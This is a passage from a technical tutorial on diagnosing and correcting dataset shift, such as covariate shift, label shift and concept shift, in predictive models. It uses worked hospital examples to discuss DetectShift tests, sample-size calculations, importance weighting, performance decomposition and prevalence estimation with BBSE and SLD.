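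Classifying a change as a prevalence shift is no safer, because it relies on finding a mixture of the source classes that fits the new data. In the hospital example, the pipeline would detect the rise in positive results, estimate a prevalence of 50%, resample the source to match and find no remaining difference. It would therefore report a prevalence shift whichever of the three explanations was true. Images contain far more detail than one yes-or-no test, so a false mixture is less likely to fit them, but the experiments do not show how often one would fit under shifts they did not include.

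### Five hypotheses to test with target labels

With labels from the target, a hospital can test the assumptions directly. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) presents DetectShift, which tests five null hypotheses. Under each, one distribution is the same in source and target: the joint distribution p(x, y), the inputs p(x), the class frequencies p(y), the inputs within each class p(x|y), or the label given the inputs p(y|x).

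To measure how far each distribution has changed, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over target cases of the logarithm of the target-to-source probability ratio. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the joint distribution it is

```
KL(x, y) = E_t[ log( p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) ) ]
```

and it splits in two ways, like the joint distribution itself:

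```
KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)
```

For the hospital example, the divergences follow from the four patient groups in each population. They add up as above, apart from rounding.

| Distribution under test | Covariate shift | Label shift | Mixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, p(x, y) | 0.069 | 0.223 | 0.111 |
| Inputs, p(x) | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Class frequencies, p(y) | 0.018 | 0.223 | 0.001 |
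| Inputs within each class, p(x\|y) | 0.051 | 0 | 0.109 |
| Label given the inputs, p(y\|x) | 0 | 0.154 | 0.041 |

The row for p(x) is the same throughout because the unlabelled data are the same. Each pure shift changes four of the five distributions, so a hospital with enough data would reject the hypothesis of no change for four of them and should check which conditional distribution is the exception. Rejecting the hypothesis that p(y|x) is unchanged is no evidence against label shift, which normally changes p(y|x) as well. Under the mixed shift, the prevalence falls only from 20% to 17.9%, so a test of p(y) might well miss the change even though both conditional distributions have changed.

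Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the divergences from labelled cases pooled from both populations. They train two classifiers to distinguish source from target cases, one using inputs and labels and the other using only inputs. They use these classifiers to estimate the probability ratios, as in one of the methods for estimating input weights. They then average the logarithm of each ratio over target cases held back from training to estimate the corresponding divergence. For class frequencies they count labels, and for the two conditional distributions they subtract one estimate from another.

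The next step is to find out how large each estimate would be by chance if the null hypothesis were true. For the joint distribution, the inputs and the class frequencies, the procedure repeatedly shuffles the records of which population each case came from. For p(x|y), it shuffles these records only within each class, so ill patients swap records only with other ill patients, and healthy patients with other healthy patients. This preserves the prevalence in each population and removes any systematic difference in inputs between the populations within a class.

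The equivalent procedure for p(y|x) would shuffle patients with identical inputs, but when the inputs are detailed, there may be no two such patients. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore use a conditional randomization test, which fits a model of p(y|x), replaces the target labels with random draws from that model, and recomputes the divergence.

The shuffling tests keep the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level even if the classifiers are bad, though bad classifiers make a real shift harder to detect. The test of p(y|x) has a weaker guarantee, because its false alarm rate can exceed the chosen level by an amount that depends on the error in the fitted model. The bound uses the difference between the fitted and true joint distributions of all the target test labels, so small errors for individual patients can add up. With many target patients, a hospital could reject covariate shift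 merely because its model of p(y|x) is slightly wrong.

The simulations do not test this weakness. Maia Polo and colleagues varied changes in p(y) and p(x|y) together in one experiment, and changes in p(x) and p(y|x) together in another. The test for each distribution rejected about 5% of the time when nothing had changed and almost always when that distribution had changed a lot. Changes in the other distribution of the pair did not affect it. But for p(y|x), they fitted a model of the correct form. They also found DetectShift considerably more powerful than other tests of p(y|x), but in that comparison they supplied the true distribution to every test.

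They also tested DetectShift on real images and product reviews, after allocating cases so that source and target differed in class frequencies but not in p(x|y). DetectShift correctly found changes in every distribution except p(x|y). The competing tests missed the change in p(y|x), so someone relying on them would have found no evidence of change in either conditional distribution. When classes overlap, a real shift must change at least one of the two, so that combination of results is a sign of low power.

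Another experiment used the diagnosis to choose a correction. The source data were handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and the target data contained a growing share of digits from another collection, USPS. DetectShift detected changes in p(x) and p(x|y) but not in p(y) or p(y|x), which suggested covariate shift. Maia Polo and colleagues then applied input weighting to a logistic regression model and found that it predicted the target digits better. This improvement is better evidence for the correction than the failure to detect a change in p(y|x).

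Maia Polo and colleagues used DetectShift to track how the mix of shifts in Brazilian credit records changed over time. The label was whether a consumer would be 30 days late with a payment within the next three months. Starting with the February 2020 data, whose labels covered the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, changes in p(y) and p(y|x) accounted for more of the total shift. The researchers speculate that lenders' relief measures, such as longer payment periods, caused this.

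Software can help locate a change before a formal test. For example, *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python library that measures distances between batches of records from different months or hospitals, either overall or within each class. The library can also train a model on one batch and evaluate it on the others. Small batches differ by chance, so a distance means little without an estimate of how much chance variation to expect.

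### How many labels a test needs

In the hospital example, the most informative patients to diagnose are those who test positive. Covariate shift implies that 50% of them are ill, and label shift, combined with the observed positive rate, implies 80%. To reject a risk of q₀ when the true risk is q₁, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, the hospital needs roughly this many labelled positives:

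```
n = [ (1.96 √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 1.28 √(q₁(1 − q₁))) / (q₁ − q₀) ]²
```

Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. The formula treats the first hospital's risks as known. For risks of 0.50 and 0.80, it gives 25 patients, but detecting smaller changes requires many more.

| True risk after a positive test | Labelled positives needed to reject a risk of 0.50 |
|---|---|
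| 0.80 | about 25 |
| 0.30 | about 60 |
| 0.60 | about 260 |
| 0.55 | about 1,050 |

The number of patients needed also depends on which hypothesis the hospital tests. Suppose the true change is covariate shift and the hospital wants to refute label shift. Checking whether the test is still positive in 80% of ill patients, when the true figure is now 89%, would take about 155 ill patients, but rejecting a risk of illness of 0.80 after a positive test would take fewer than 25 patients.

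The hospital must choose these patients at random from all those who test positive. If doctors order a definitive diagnosis only for people who look unwell, the share who turn out to be ill will be too high. The hospital may then mistake covariate shift for label shift.

Suppose the hospital diagnoses 25 randomly chosen positives. It can reject a risk of 0.50 if 18 or more are ill, and a risk of 0.80 if 15 or fewer are ill. If 16 or 17 are ill, which happens about 9% of the time under either shift, it can reject neither. The two risks cannot both be correct, so failing to reject one does not confirm it.

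This problem is more dangerous under the mixed shift. If the true risk after a positive test is 0.30, a sample of 25 will almost certainly let the hospital reject the 0.80 expected under label shift, but gives it only about an even chance of rejecting the 0.50 expected under covariate shift. If the hospital considers only these two pure shifts, it may conclude by elimination that covariate shift has occurred.

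A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. If 16 of 25 patients are ill, the 95% interval for the risk runs from about 43% to 82%. If different values in that range would lead to different treatments, the hospital needs more labels. For a risk near 50%, narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side takes about 385 patients.

By contrast, a test on a very large sample can reject an assumption that is nearly true. With 100,000 labelled patients, a hospital could reject covariate shift because the risk after a positive test had moved from 0.50 to 0.51. Lipton and colleagues note that label shift can be a useful approximation even when it is not exactly true, and the same holds for covariate shift. The size of the change therefore matters as well as its statistical significance.

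Running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and a hospital tests all five DetectShift hypotheses at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection can be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by testing each hypothesis at the 1% level. In the hospital example, this raises the number of labelled positives needed to distinguish 0.50 from 0.80 from 25 to 36. Repeating the tests every month adds more chances for a false alarm and so requires a further correction.

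Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but they also make it easier to miss a wrong assumption, which is a drawback when choosing a correction. A hospital that already favours one correction can avoid some of this trade-off by testing only the assumption behind it, such as an unchanged p(x|y) for prior adjustment.

Sometimes the tests will refute both assumptions. For example, Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for predicting acute kidney injury. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. Both the frequency of kidney injury and its relationship to the inputs had changed.

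## Weighting by inputs when the meaning of the inputs has changed

Weighting by inputs can turn a nearly correct prediction into a badly wrong one when the model is simpler than the one used for the test with two results. That model estimated the risk separately for each result, so the weights cancelled and did no harm. A hospital that has ruled out label shift, or has run no tests at all, may therefore weight by inputs in the mistaken belief that the worst outcome is wasted effort.

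Suppose a model must give every patient the same predicted risk of a disease. At the first hospital, 10% of patients arrive with a referral from a family doctor. Doctors there refer only people who look seriously ill, so 80% of referred patients have the disease, compared with 30% of the others. Doctors near the second hospital refer far more freely, so referred patients make up 60% of its intake, but only 30% of them have the disease, the same share as among the others.

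```
Prediction without weights:   0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.35
Prediction with weights:      0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.60
True rate in the target:      0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.30
```

The unweighted prediction is 5 percentage points too high, and the weighted one is 30 points too high. Weighting raises the excess Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.09.

Input weighting gives each referred source patient a weight of 0.60/0.10 = 6 and each of the others a weight of 0.40/0.90 = 0.44. Out of 1,000 source patients, the 100 with referrals count as 600. Only their labels are out of date, so weighting gives the outdated labels more influence on the fit.

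The unweighted prediction was nearly right because two errors almost cancelled. The source had too few referred patients, which lowered the prediction by 25 points, and its referred patients were ill more often than those in the target, which raised it by 30. Weighting removed only the first error, leaving the prediction 30 points too high. In general, weighting fits the model to a population with the target's inputs and the source's relationship between inputs and labels, p_t(x) p_s(y|x). If p(y|x) has changed, that population differs from the target, and collecting more source data only fits the model more precisely to the wrong population.

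Weighting can still be a good choice when p(y|x) has changed slightly. In this example, it works better than making no correction if more than about 59% of the second hospital's referred patients are ill. Weighting is riskiest when the same cause makes one kind of case more common and also changes p(y|x) for those cases, as freer referral did here.

### The effective sample size

Weighting also makes predictions less stable, even when the shift really is covariate shift. If each outcome has the same noise variance σ², the weighted average of n outcomes has a variance of σ² × mean(w²)/n, provided the weights average 1. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, derive the same factor for weights that make the source's average features equal the target's. An unweighted average would have this variance with only

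```
n_eff = n / mean(w²)
```

cases, which is the effective sample size. For weights that do not average 1, the formula is (Σw)²/Σw².

In the referral example, the mean squared weight is 0.90 × 0.44² + 0.10 × 6² = 3.78, so 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of about 265. With the two-result test, where the weights were only 1.56 and 0.74, the effective sample size would be about 870.

A hospital can compute this number before training anything because it doesn't use labels. For the same reason, a high value is no evidence that p(y|x) has stayed the same. In the referral example, increasing the number of source patients from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error of the weighted prediction from about 2.5 points to 0.25 points, but the prediction is still 30 points too high.

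### Models that do not respond to the weights

Under covariate shift, weights make a lasting difference only if the model class does not contain the true function, as Gogolashvili and colleagues showed for kernel ridge regression. If p(y|x) has changed instead, weighting is dangerous under the same condition, because the weights pull a model too simple to fit every kind of case towards outdated labels. In the referral example, a model with a separate risk for each group would predict 0.30 and 0.80 with or without weights. But this flexibility does not protect it from the change in p(y|x). Its excess Brier score is 0.15, worse than the weighted constant's 0.09, because it fully reproduces the outdated risk of referred patients.

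Large neural networks are extremely flexible models. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks with weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of it, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The influence of the weights therefore depends on a regularization setting unrelated to the shift. Kimura and Hino report that batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network, also restored part of the effect.

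*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) presents a theory of why this happens. Once a network can classify every training case correctly, further training mostly widens the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest cases. The weights don't affect which boundary has the widest margin. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, the theory also allows for weighting to improve a network's performance on new cases.

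*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated some of these experiments on a small scale. Vo trained networks on 10,000 images of cats and dogs, using weights as unequal as 128:1. After about 230 passes through the data, every version classified roughly half of the cat and dog test images as dogs. On artificial points arranged in two interlocking crescents, the weights permanently moved the boundary of a logistic regression, which cannot separate the crescents, but not the boundary of a small neural network, which can.

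Both studies mainly weighted by class. Vo added an experiment on covariate shift, in which networks learned to tell animals from vehicles. The ratio of cats to dogs, or of cars to trucks, differed between training and test images. Weighting brought no improvement, but all the networks scored about 50.3%, including one trained without shift. Guessing would score about 50%, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about weighting. The studies do show that a practitioner who weights a network and sees little change has learned nothing about the type of shift.

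### How dropping a feature can destroy covariate shift

Whether p(y|x) has changed depends on what x includes. Suppose that at both hospitals, 90% of patients with severe symptoms and 20% of those with mild symptoms are ill, whether or not a doctor referred them. At the first hospital, six in seven referred patients have severe symptoms, compared with one in seven of the others. At the second hospital, one in seven patients in both groups has severe symptoms. These figures produce the illness rates above for referred patients, 80% at the first hospital and 30% at the second. The change is a pure covariate shift if x includes severity, but p(y|x) differs between the hospitals if severity is dropped and referral is kept.

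Applying a cut-off to a measurement caused the same problem, and Tasche proves when it can happen. A reduced set of features is certain to preserve covariate shift only if it is sufficient, meaning that in the source it gives the same probability of each label as the full set does. The proof requires that every kind of case in the target also occur in the source. In this example, severity is sufficient because referral adds no information about illness once severity is known, but referral alone is not sufficient. As before, label shift does not have this problem.

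The choice of features affects both the bias and the effective sample size:

| Features used for the weights | Weighted prediction (truth 0.30) | Effective sample size from 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | 0.60 | 265 |
| Referral and severity | 0.30 | 53 |
| Severity | 0.30 | 971 |

Weighting by both features removes the bias, but about 14 patients with referrals and mild symptoms each get a weight of 36 and together make up half of the total weight. Weighting by severity alone also removes the bias, with almost no loss of precision. A hospital can test sufficiency on its labelled source cases by checking whether adding the omitted feature changes the predicted risk. This check cannot show whether covariate shift held for the full set of features.

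### Splitting a loss of performance into its causes

Once some target labels are available, a hospital can estimate how much of a model's deterioration comes from different inputs and how much from a changed p(y|x). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for this. Let R_s(x) be the model's average loss on source cases with inputs x, and R_t(x) its average loss on target cases with the same inputs. The two are comparable only for inputs that occur in both populations, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution that is high where both populations have many cases and low where either has few:

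```
p_shared(x) ∝ p_s(x) p_t(x) / [p_s(x) + p_t(x)]
```

The total change in loss is then a sum of three differences:

```
E_t[R_t] − E_s[R_s] =  E_shared[R_s] − E_s[R_s]         (familiar but harder inputs)
                     + E_shared[R_t] − E_shared[R_s]    (changed p(y|x))
                     + E_t[R_t] − E_shared[R_t]         (inputs rare in the source)
```

The top line is large when the target has more of the cases that the model already handled badly in the source. Input weighting may help here. The middle line compares the two populations on the same mix of inputs, so any difference comes from p(y|x). If it is large, the remedy is to collect new labels or add a missing feature. The bottom line is large when the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the source, and the remedy is to label such cases and retrain.

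Cai and colleagues estimate these terms by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. They weight each source case by the probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the probability that it came from the source, after adjusting for unequal sample sizes. These weights cannot become arbitrarily large, as ordinary importance weights can. The method needs enough target labels to evaluate a model, but not enough to train one.

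The names of the three terms can mislead, as the referral example shows. Suppose the model predicts 0.30 for patients without a referral and 0.80 for those with one, and does not use severity. Its Brier score rises from 0.205 at the first hospital to 0.36 at the second. The decomposition splits this increase of 0.155 into −0.007 for harder inputs, 0.071 for changed p(y|x) and 0.091 for inputs rare in the source. Yet the changed risk of referred patients caused the whole increase. If 80% of them had still been ill, the score would have improved to 0.18. More than half of the increase appears under rare inputs because that term uses target labels, and referred patients are more common in the target than in the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues point out that one input term uses source labels and the other target labels, and that the division between the two is partly arbitrary. A hospital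 that adds the two input terms together and calls the sum "covariate shift" could choose weighting when it needs new labels.

Their experiments with US census data show the covariate shift assumption both failing and holding. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who was employed, deliberately leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the decomposition attributed much of the loss to a change in p(y|x). When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

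They also trained a model on data with too many people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The decomposition attributed most of the loss to the inputs, and weighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The model was a random forest, which is a flexible method, so flexibility does not always make weights redundant in practice. The size of the gain is surprising because in a companion experiment, where the original training data contained nobody over 25, a new model trained on people of all ages reached only 73% on the general population.

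### How often p(y|x) changes in practice

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this decomposition to five tabular datasets in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Three of the datasets come from the US census, and the other two cover road accidents and taxi rides. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, and they examined 169 pairs of source and target, such as two states or two years. Among pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, changes in p(y|x) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of cases and over 60% of it in 70.2%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 80% as the share of pairs in which p(y|x) was the main cause. It presents 87.2% and 70.2% as percentages of 169 pairs, but neither corresponds to a whole number of pairs. The set that passed the threshold was probably smaller, and 41 and 33 pairs out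 of 47 would fit both figures.

They selected seven pairs for closer study. The last column below shows how much of the variation in target accuracy is explained by a straight-line relationship with source accuracy, across all methods and settings.

| Task, source and target | Loss of accuracy, in points | Share due to p(y\|x) | Variation explained by source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
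| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi ride duration, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income in California, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

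Liu and colleagues created the last pair by resampling, because large changes in the inputs alone were uncommon in their data. In the two pairs where inputs accounted for most of the loss, methods that did well on the source usually did well on the target. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy much less reliably where changes in p(y|x) accounted for most of the loss. The ranking of methods also varied between targets for the same task and source. There is therefore little reason to expect the best method on a benchmark with covariate shift to also be the best when p(y|x) changes.

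Methods that combine many decision trees were competitive on the target in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods did. Their advantage may just come from fitting the source better. None of the 22 methods weighted inputs by p_t(x)/p_s(x), so WhyShift shows how often the assumption behind that correction fails, but not how much harm the correction does.

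Missing features explain at least some of the failures. When Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to the income model, the loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, but the same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota. A hospital should therefore choose extra features for each target site, since a feature that reduces the problem to covariate shift at one site may not help at another.

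*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) presents a method for finding existing features whose meaning has changed. It keeps the source model fixed and uses labelled target cases to fit a correction to the model's output, with a penalty that sets most of the correction's coefficients to zero. The features with nonzero coefficients are the ones whose meaning may have changed. Using this method on medical records, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder found that respiratory failure was less strongly associated with COVID-19 hospitalization after the Omicron variant appeared. Such a correction replaces outdated relationships, whereas weighting by inputs can only give them more weight.

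Standard corrections may still help with some of the 87% of shifts in the WhyShift result. Its decomposition distinguishes only between p(x) and p(y|x), and label shift changes both, so some of the losses it attributes to p(y|x) may come from different class frequencies, which prior adjustment can handle. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) similarly concludes that better handling of label shift may reduce losses. It also suggests that improvements in source accuracy are likely to carry over to the target, which is a more optimistic finding than WhyShift's. The two findings are compatible if models with higher source accuracy tend to do better overall but their order on any one target remains hard to predict.

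The percentages also don't apply directly to images or text. Liu and colleagues suspect that p(y|x) is more stable there, because pixels and words usually contain most of what a person needs to assign the label, whereas a census record leaves out much of what determines someone's income. They cannot test this with their data. Cai and colleagues studied a network that classified land use in satellite images from different years and regions. Under ordinary training, most of its loss came from changes in the distribution of its internal features, and less came from changes in the relationship between those features and the label. However, one network is weak evidence about a whole type of data. It is also unclear whether the percentages apply to medicine, since all of Liu and colleagues' tables concern economics or transport.

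### Partial weights

A common response to these problems is to weaken the weighting, either by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 or by clipping them at a maximum value. In the referral example, taking the square root of the weights gives a prediction of 0.445, which is between the unweighted and fully weighted predictions.

| Weights | Prediction | Effective sample size from 1,000 | Excess Brier score if 30% of referred patients are ill | Excess if 80% are still ill |
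|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| Square root | 0.445 | 714 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Full | 0.60 | 265 | 0.09 | 0 |

Taking the square root of the weights keeps the excess below 0.025 in both cases and nearly triples the effective sample size compared with full weights. It looks like an attractive hedge when we don't know which case applies, unless hardly any referred patients were ill. Then even partial weights would move the prediction further from the truth than using no weights.

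The theory behind partial weights concerns variance. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that clipping the weights at a well-chosen maximum can make the model approach the best available function faster than the exact weights do. Their proof assumes covariate shift, so it does not show how far to reduce the weights when p(y|x) may have changed. Unlabelled target cases cannot be used to determine this either, because the best power for the weights depends on the target risks.

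### Treating part of the shift as random

Jin and Rothenhäusler divide the shift into a systematic part and a random part, and weight only for the systematic part. For example, a hospital that specializes in older patients differs systematically from others. Referral habits, local staffing and other small influences also make many combinations of features and outcomes slightly more or less common, in no particular direction. Weights chosen to match every such fluctuation in the inputs add variance and still miss the fluctuations in the outcomes. The method estimates an average for the target, such as the prevalence of the outcome or the effect of a treatment, not a risk for each patient.

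In their model, the ratio of target to source probability is

```
p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) = w_D(x_D) × (random factor for the cell containing x and y)
```

Here D is the set of features that shift systematically, and w_D is an ordinary input weight that uses only those features. The cells are many small groups of similar cases. Each cell has a random factor that averages about 1, and because the cells involve outcomes as well as inputs, these factors change p(y|x) too. A single number, δ², measures the strength of this random shift on the same scale as sampling error. With no systematic shift, an average from n_s source cases is about as accurate as one from 1/(1/n_s + δ²) target cases. If δ² is 0.001, then 10,000 source cases are equivalent to about 909 target cases, and no amount of source data is equivalent to more than 1,000.

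The estimate of the target average combines weighted source errors with predictions for the target:

```
estimate = average over source of w_D(x_D) [y − m(x)]  +  average over target of m(x)
```

The prediction m(x) is a mixture of one model that uses all features and one that uses only the features in D. The share given to the full model is

```
λ = (w_D/n_s + δ²) / (w_D/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t)
```

With few target cases, 1/n_t is large and the estimate relies more on the smaller model, because the average of the other features over so few cases is noisy. With a strong random shift or many target cases, the estimate relies more on the full model and on the target's own inputs.

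A diagnostic checks whether D has captured the systematic part. The analyst predicts each feature outside D from the features in D and keeps the residual, the part the prediction misses. The analyst subtracts the target average of the residuals from their weighted source average and divides the difference by a standard error that includes δ². If D is adequate, the result should behave like a draw from a standard normal distribution. With ten features to check, an absolute value above about 2.81 suggests that D is missing something, and the analyst can add the features with the largest absolute values to D until none exceeds the threshold.

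Jin and Rothenhäusler tested the approach on three multi-site datasets against two methods that assume covariate shift. In a replication project whose 25 laboratories had no obvious systematic differences, a version without systematic weights reduced the typical error by up to 40% for one hypothesis. In a study that deliberately recruited different kinds of participants, the hybrid version usually had the lowest error. After correction, the residual differences in a few representative pairs of sites looked roughly normally distributed, as the model predicts. The third test estimated the share of people with high incomes in US states. The new methods again had smaller errors, but their 95% intervals missed the true share too often for several states, including California and New York.

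Those misses may come from the assumption that the same δ² applies to both features and outcomes. The method estimates δ² from features alone, since the target has no labels, but outcomes may shift more than features. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest repeating the analysis with a larger δ² for the outcome. The diagnostic also uses only features. A systematic shift that affected all features about equally could raise the estimate of δ² without triggering a warning, and a systematic change in p(y|x) need not show up in the features.

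In the referral example without severity, the hybrid method would not recover the true rate of 30%. If the hospital treats referral as a systematic shift, the estimate is 0.60 and no other features are left to check. If it treats referral as part of the random shift, the estimate is still about 0.60, but δ² becomes so large that the 95% interval covers every possible rate.

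## Adjusting class frequencies when the classes themselves have changed

Prior adjustment uses only one weight per class, so it usually avoids the extreme weights that make input weighting unstable. But it requires knowing the new prevalence, which a hospital often has to estimate from the model's predictions for undiagnosed patients. If the test itself has changed, this estimate counts the effect as a change in prevalence, and the resulting error affects every patient's predicted risk.

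### Estimating prevalence from predicted labels

Lipton and colleagues call their method black-box shift estimation (BBSE) because it uses only the labels that a model predicts. Let C be the source confusion matrix, where C_ij is the share of source cases with predicted label i and true label j. Let μ_i be the share of target cases with predicted label i. Under label shift, patients with a given true label receive each predicted label as often as before, so

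```
μ_i = Σ_j p_s(predicted i | true j) p_t(j) = Σ_j C_ij [p_t(j) / p_s(j)]
```

The ratio in brackets is the class weight w_j. In matrix form, μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ. The hospital can estimate C from labelled source cases and μ from unlabelled target cases.

With the four patient groups at the first hospital and the 50% positive rate at the second, the two equations are

```
0.16 w_ill + 0.16 w_healthy = 0.50     (positive tests)
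0.04 w_ill + 0.64 w_healthy = 0.50     (negative tests)
```

The solution is w_ill = 2.5 and w_healthy = 0.625. The estimated prevalence is 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.50. The ratio of the weights is 4, which is the factor by which prior adjustment multiplied the odds of disease in this example.

With two classes, the calculation reduces to a single formula. Let t be the true positive rate (the share of ill patients who test positive), f the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients who do), and μ the share of all target patients who test positive. The estimated prevalence is

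```
π̂ = (μ − f) / (t − f)
```

Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of the method in 1966. They added a proof for modern classifiers. Under label shift and the same two conditions as for black-box shift detection, the estimated weights approach the true ones as both samples grow, even if the model is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. However, the model's errors must occur at the same rate in source and target, because the formula corrects the target's predictions with error rates from the source.

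### Estimating prevalence from predicted probabilities

BBSE ignores how confident each prediction is. The maximum-likelihood alternative, which Saerens and colleagues proposed together with their rescaling formula, uses the predicted probabilities. It is known as SLD, after its three inventors. It looks for the class frequencies that make the target inputs most probable, by maximising

```
Σ_i log Σ_j p_t(j) p_s(j|x_i) / p_s(j)
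```

over the new frequencies p_t(j), where i runs over the target cases and j over the classes. By Bayes' rule, p_s(j|x)/p_s(j) is proportional to p(x|j), so the inner sum measures how probable an input is in a population with the new class frequencies.

SLD finds the maximum by expectation-maximisation. It starts with the source prevalence as its estimate and rescales every target patient's probability to the current estimate. It then takes the average of the rescaled probabilities as the next estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

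In the hospital example, the estimates rise from 27.9% to 34.8%, 40.0%, 43.5% and so on towards 50%, which is the answer under label shift. The first estimate is exactly the answer under covariate shift, because the first round averages the model's original probabilities. A hospital that stops after one round has therefore assumed covariate shift.

For a test with only two results, SLD and BBSE give the same estimates. With richer inputs, SLD can use the difference between a probability of 0.55 and one of 0.95, but those probabilities must be accurate in the source.

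### A new scanner

Suppose the test is a scan, and the second hospital has a newer scanner that finds more harmless abnormalities. At both hospitals, the true prevalence is 20% and the test is positive in 80% of ill patients. But its specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative, is 80% at the first hospital and 70% at the second.

```
Positive tests:         0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.40
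Estimated prevalence:   (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.33
```

BBSE and SLD both estimate a prevalence of 33%. The class weights are 1.67 and 0.83, so prior adjustment doubles every patient's predicted odds of disease. For patients who test positive, the adjustment raises the predictions when it should lower them, because a positive result from the new scanner is weaker evidence of disease than one from the old scanner.

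| | Risk after a positive test | Risk after a negative test | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.40 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Model without correction | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| Model with prior adjustment | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.030 |

The correction makes the excess score about seven times as large. At the earlier treatment threshold of 10%, it also leads doctors to treat everyone who tests negative. That is 600 of every 1,000 patients, of whom 560 are healthy.

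### Where the error comes from

The size of the error follows from the formula for π̂. Let t and f be the source rates as before, t′ and f′ the rates in the target, and π the true target prevalence. The share of positive tests is then π t′ + (1 − π) f′. Putting this into the formula and subtracting π gives

```
π̂ − π = [ π (t′ − t) + (1 − π)(f′ − f) ] / (t − f)
```

The numerator is the change in the rate of positive tests that is not caused by a change in prevalence. With the new scanner it is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.60 gives an error of about 13 percentage points.

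The denominator measures how well the classifier separates the classes. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that ignores its input, so a weaker classifier makes the error larger. The table shows the effect of a 10-point rise in the false positive rate for classifiers of different quality, all at a true prevalence of 20%.

| True and false positive rates in the source | t − f | Estimated prevalence |
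|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 0.90 | 29% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.60 | 33% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 60% |

Prevalence estimates for rare diseases are especially sensitive to a change in the false positive rate, because nearly all patients are healthy. If the true prevalence is 1% and the false positive rate rises from 20% to 22%, the estimate in the hospital example is 4.3%, more than four times the true value.

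The two terms in the numerator can also cancel. Suppose the false positive rate rises from 20% to 30%, as before, but the scanner also misses more disease, so the true positive rate falls from 80% to 40%. Then 32% of patients test positive, as at the first hospital, and the estimated prevalence is a correct 20%. But the model still predicts a risk of 0.50 after a positive test, while the true risk has fallen to 0.25. Prior adjustment may therefore be invalid even if a hospital's prevalence estimate agrees with a disease registry.

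Sometimes the estimate falls outside the possible range. If a better scanner halves the false positive rate to 10% and the true prevalence is 10%, then 17% of patients test positive and the formula gives a prevalence of −5%. Software commonly replaces such a value with zero. If the estimate is too far below zero to be due to chance, the data fail the mixture test for label shift, and setting the estimate to zero hides that failure. Prior adjustment would then assign every patient a risk of zero.

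With more than two classes, the error has the same form. Let M_s and M_t hold the rates of each predicted label within each true class, in source and target:

```
estimated p_t(y) − true p_t(y) = M_s⁻¹ (M_t − M_s) p_t(y)
```

If the classifier confuses two classes almost completely, M_s is nearly singular, and its inverse can turn a small change in error rates into a large change in the estimated frequencies.

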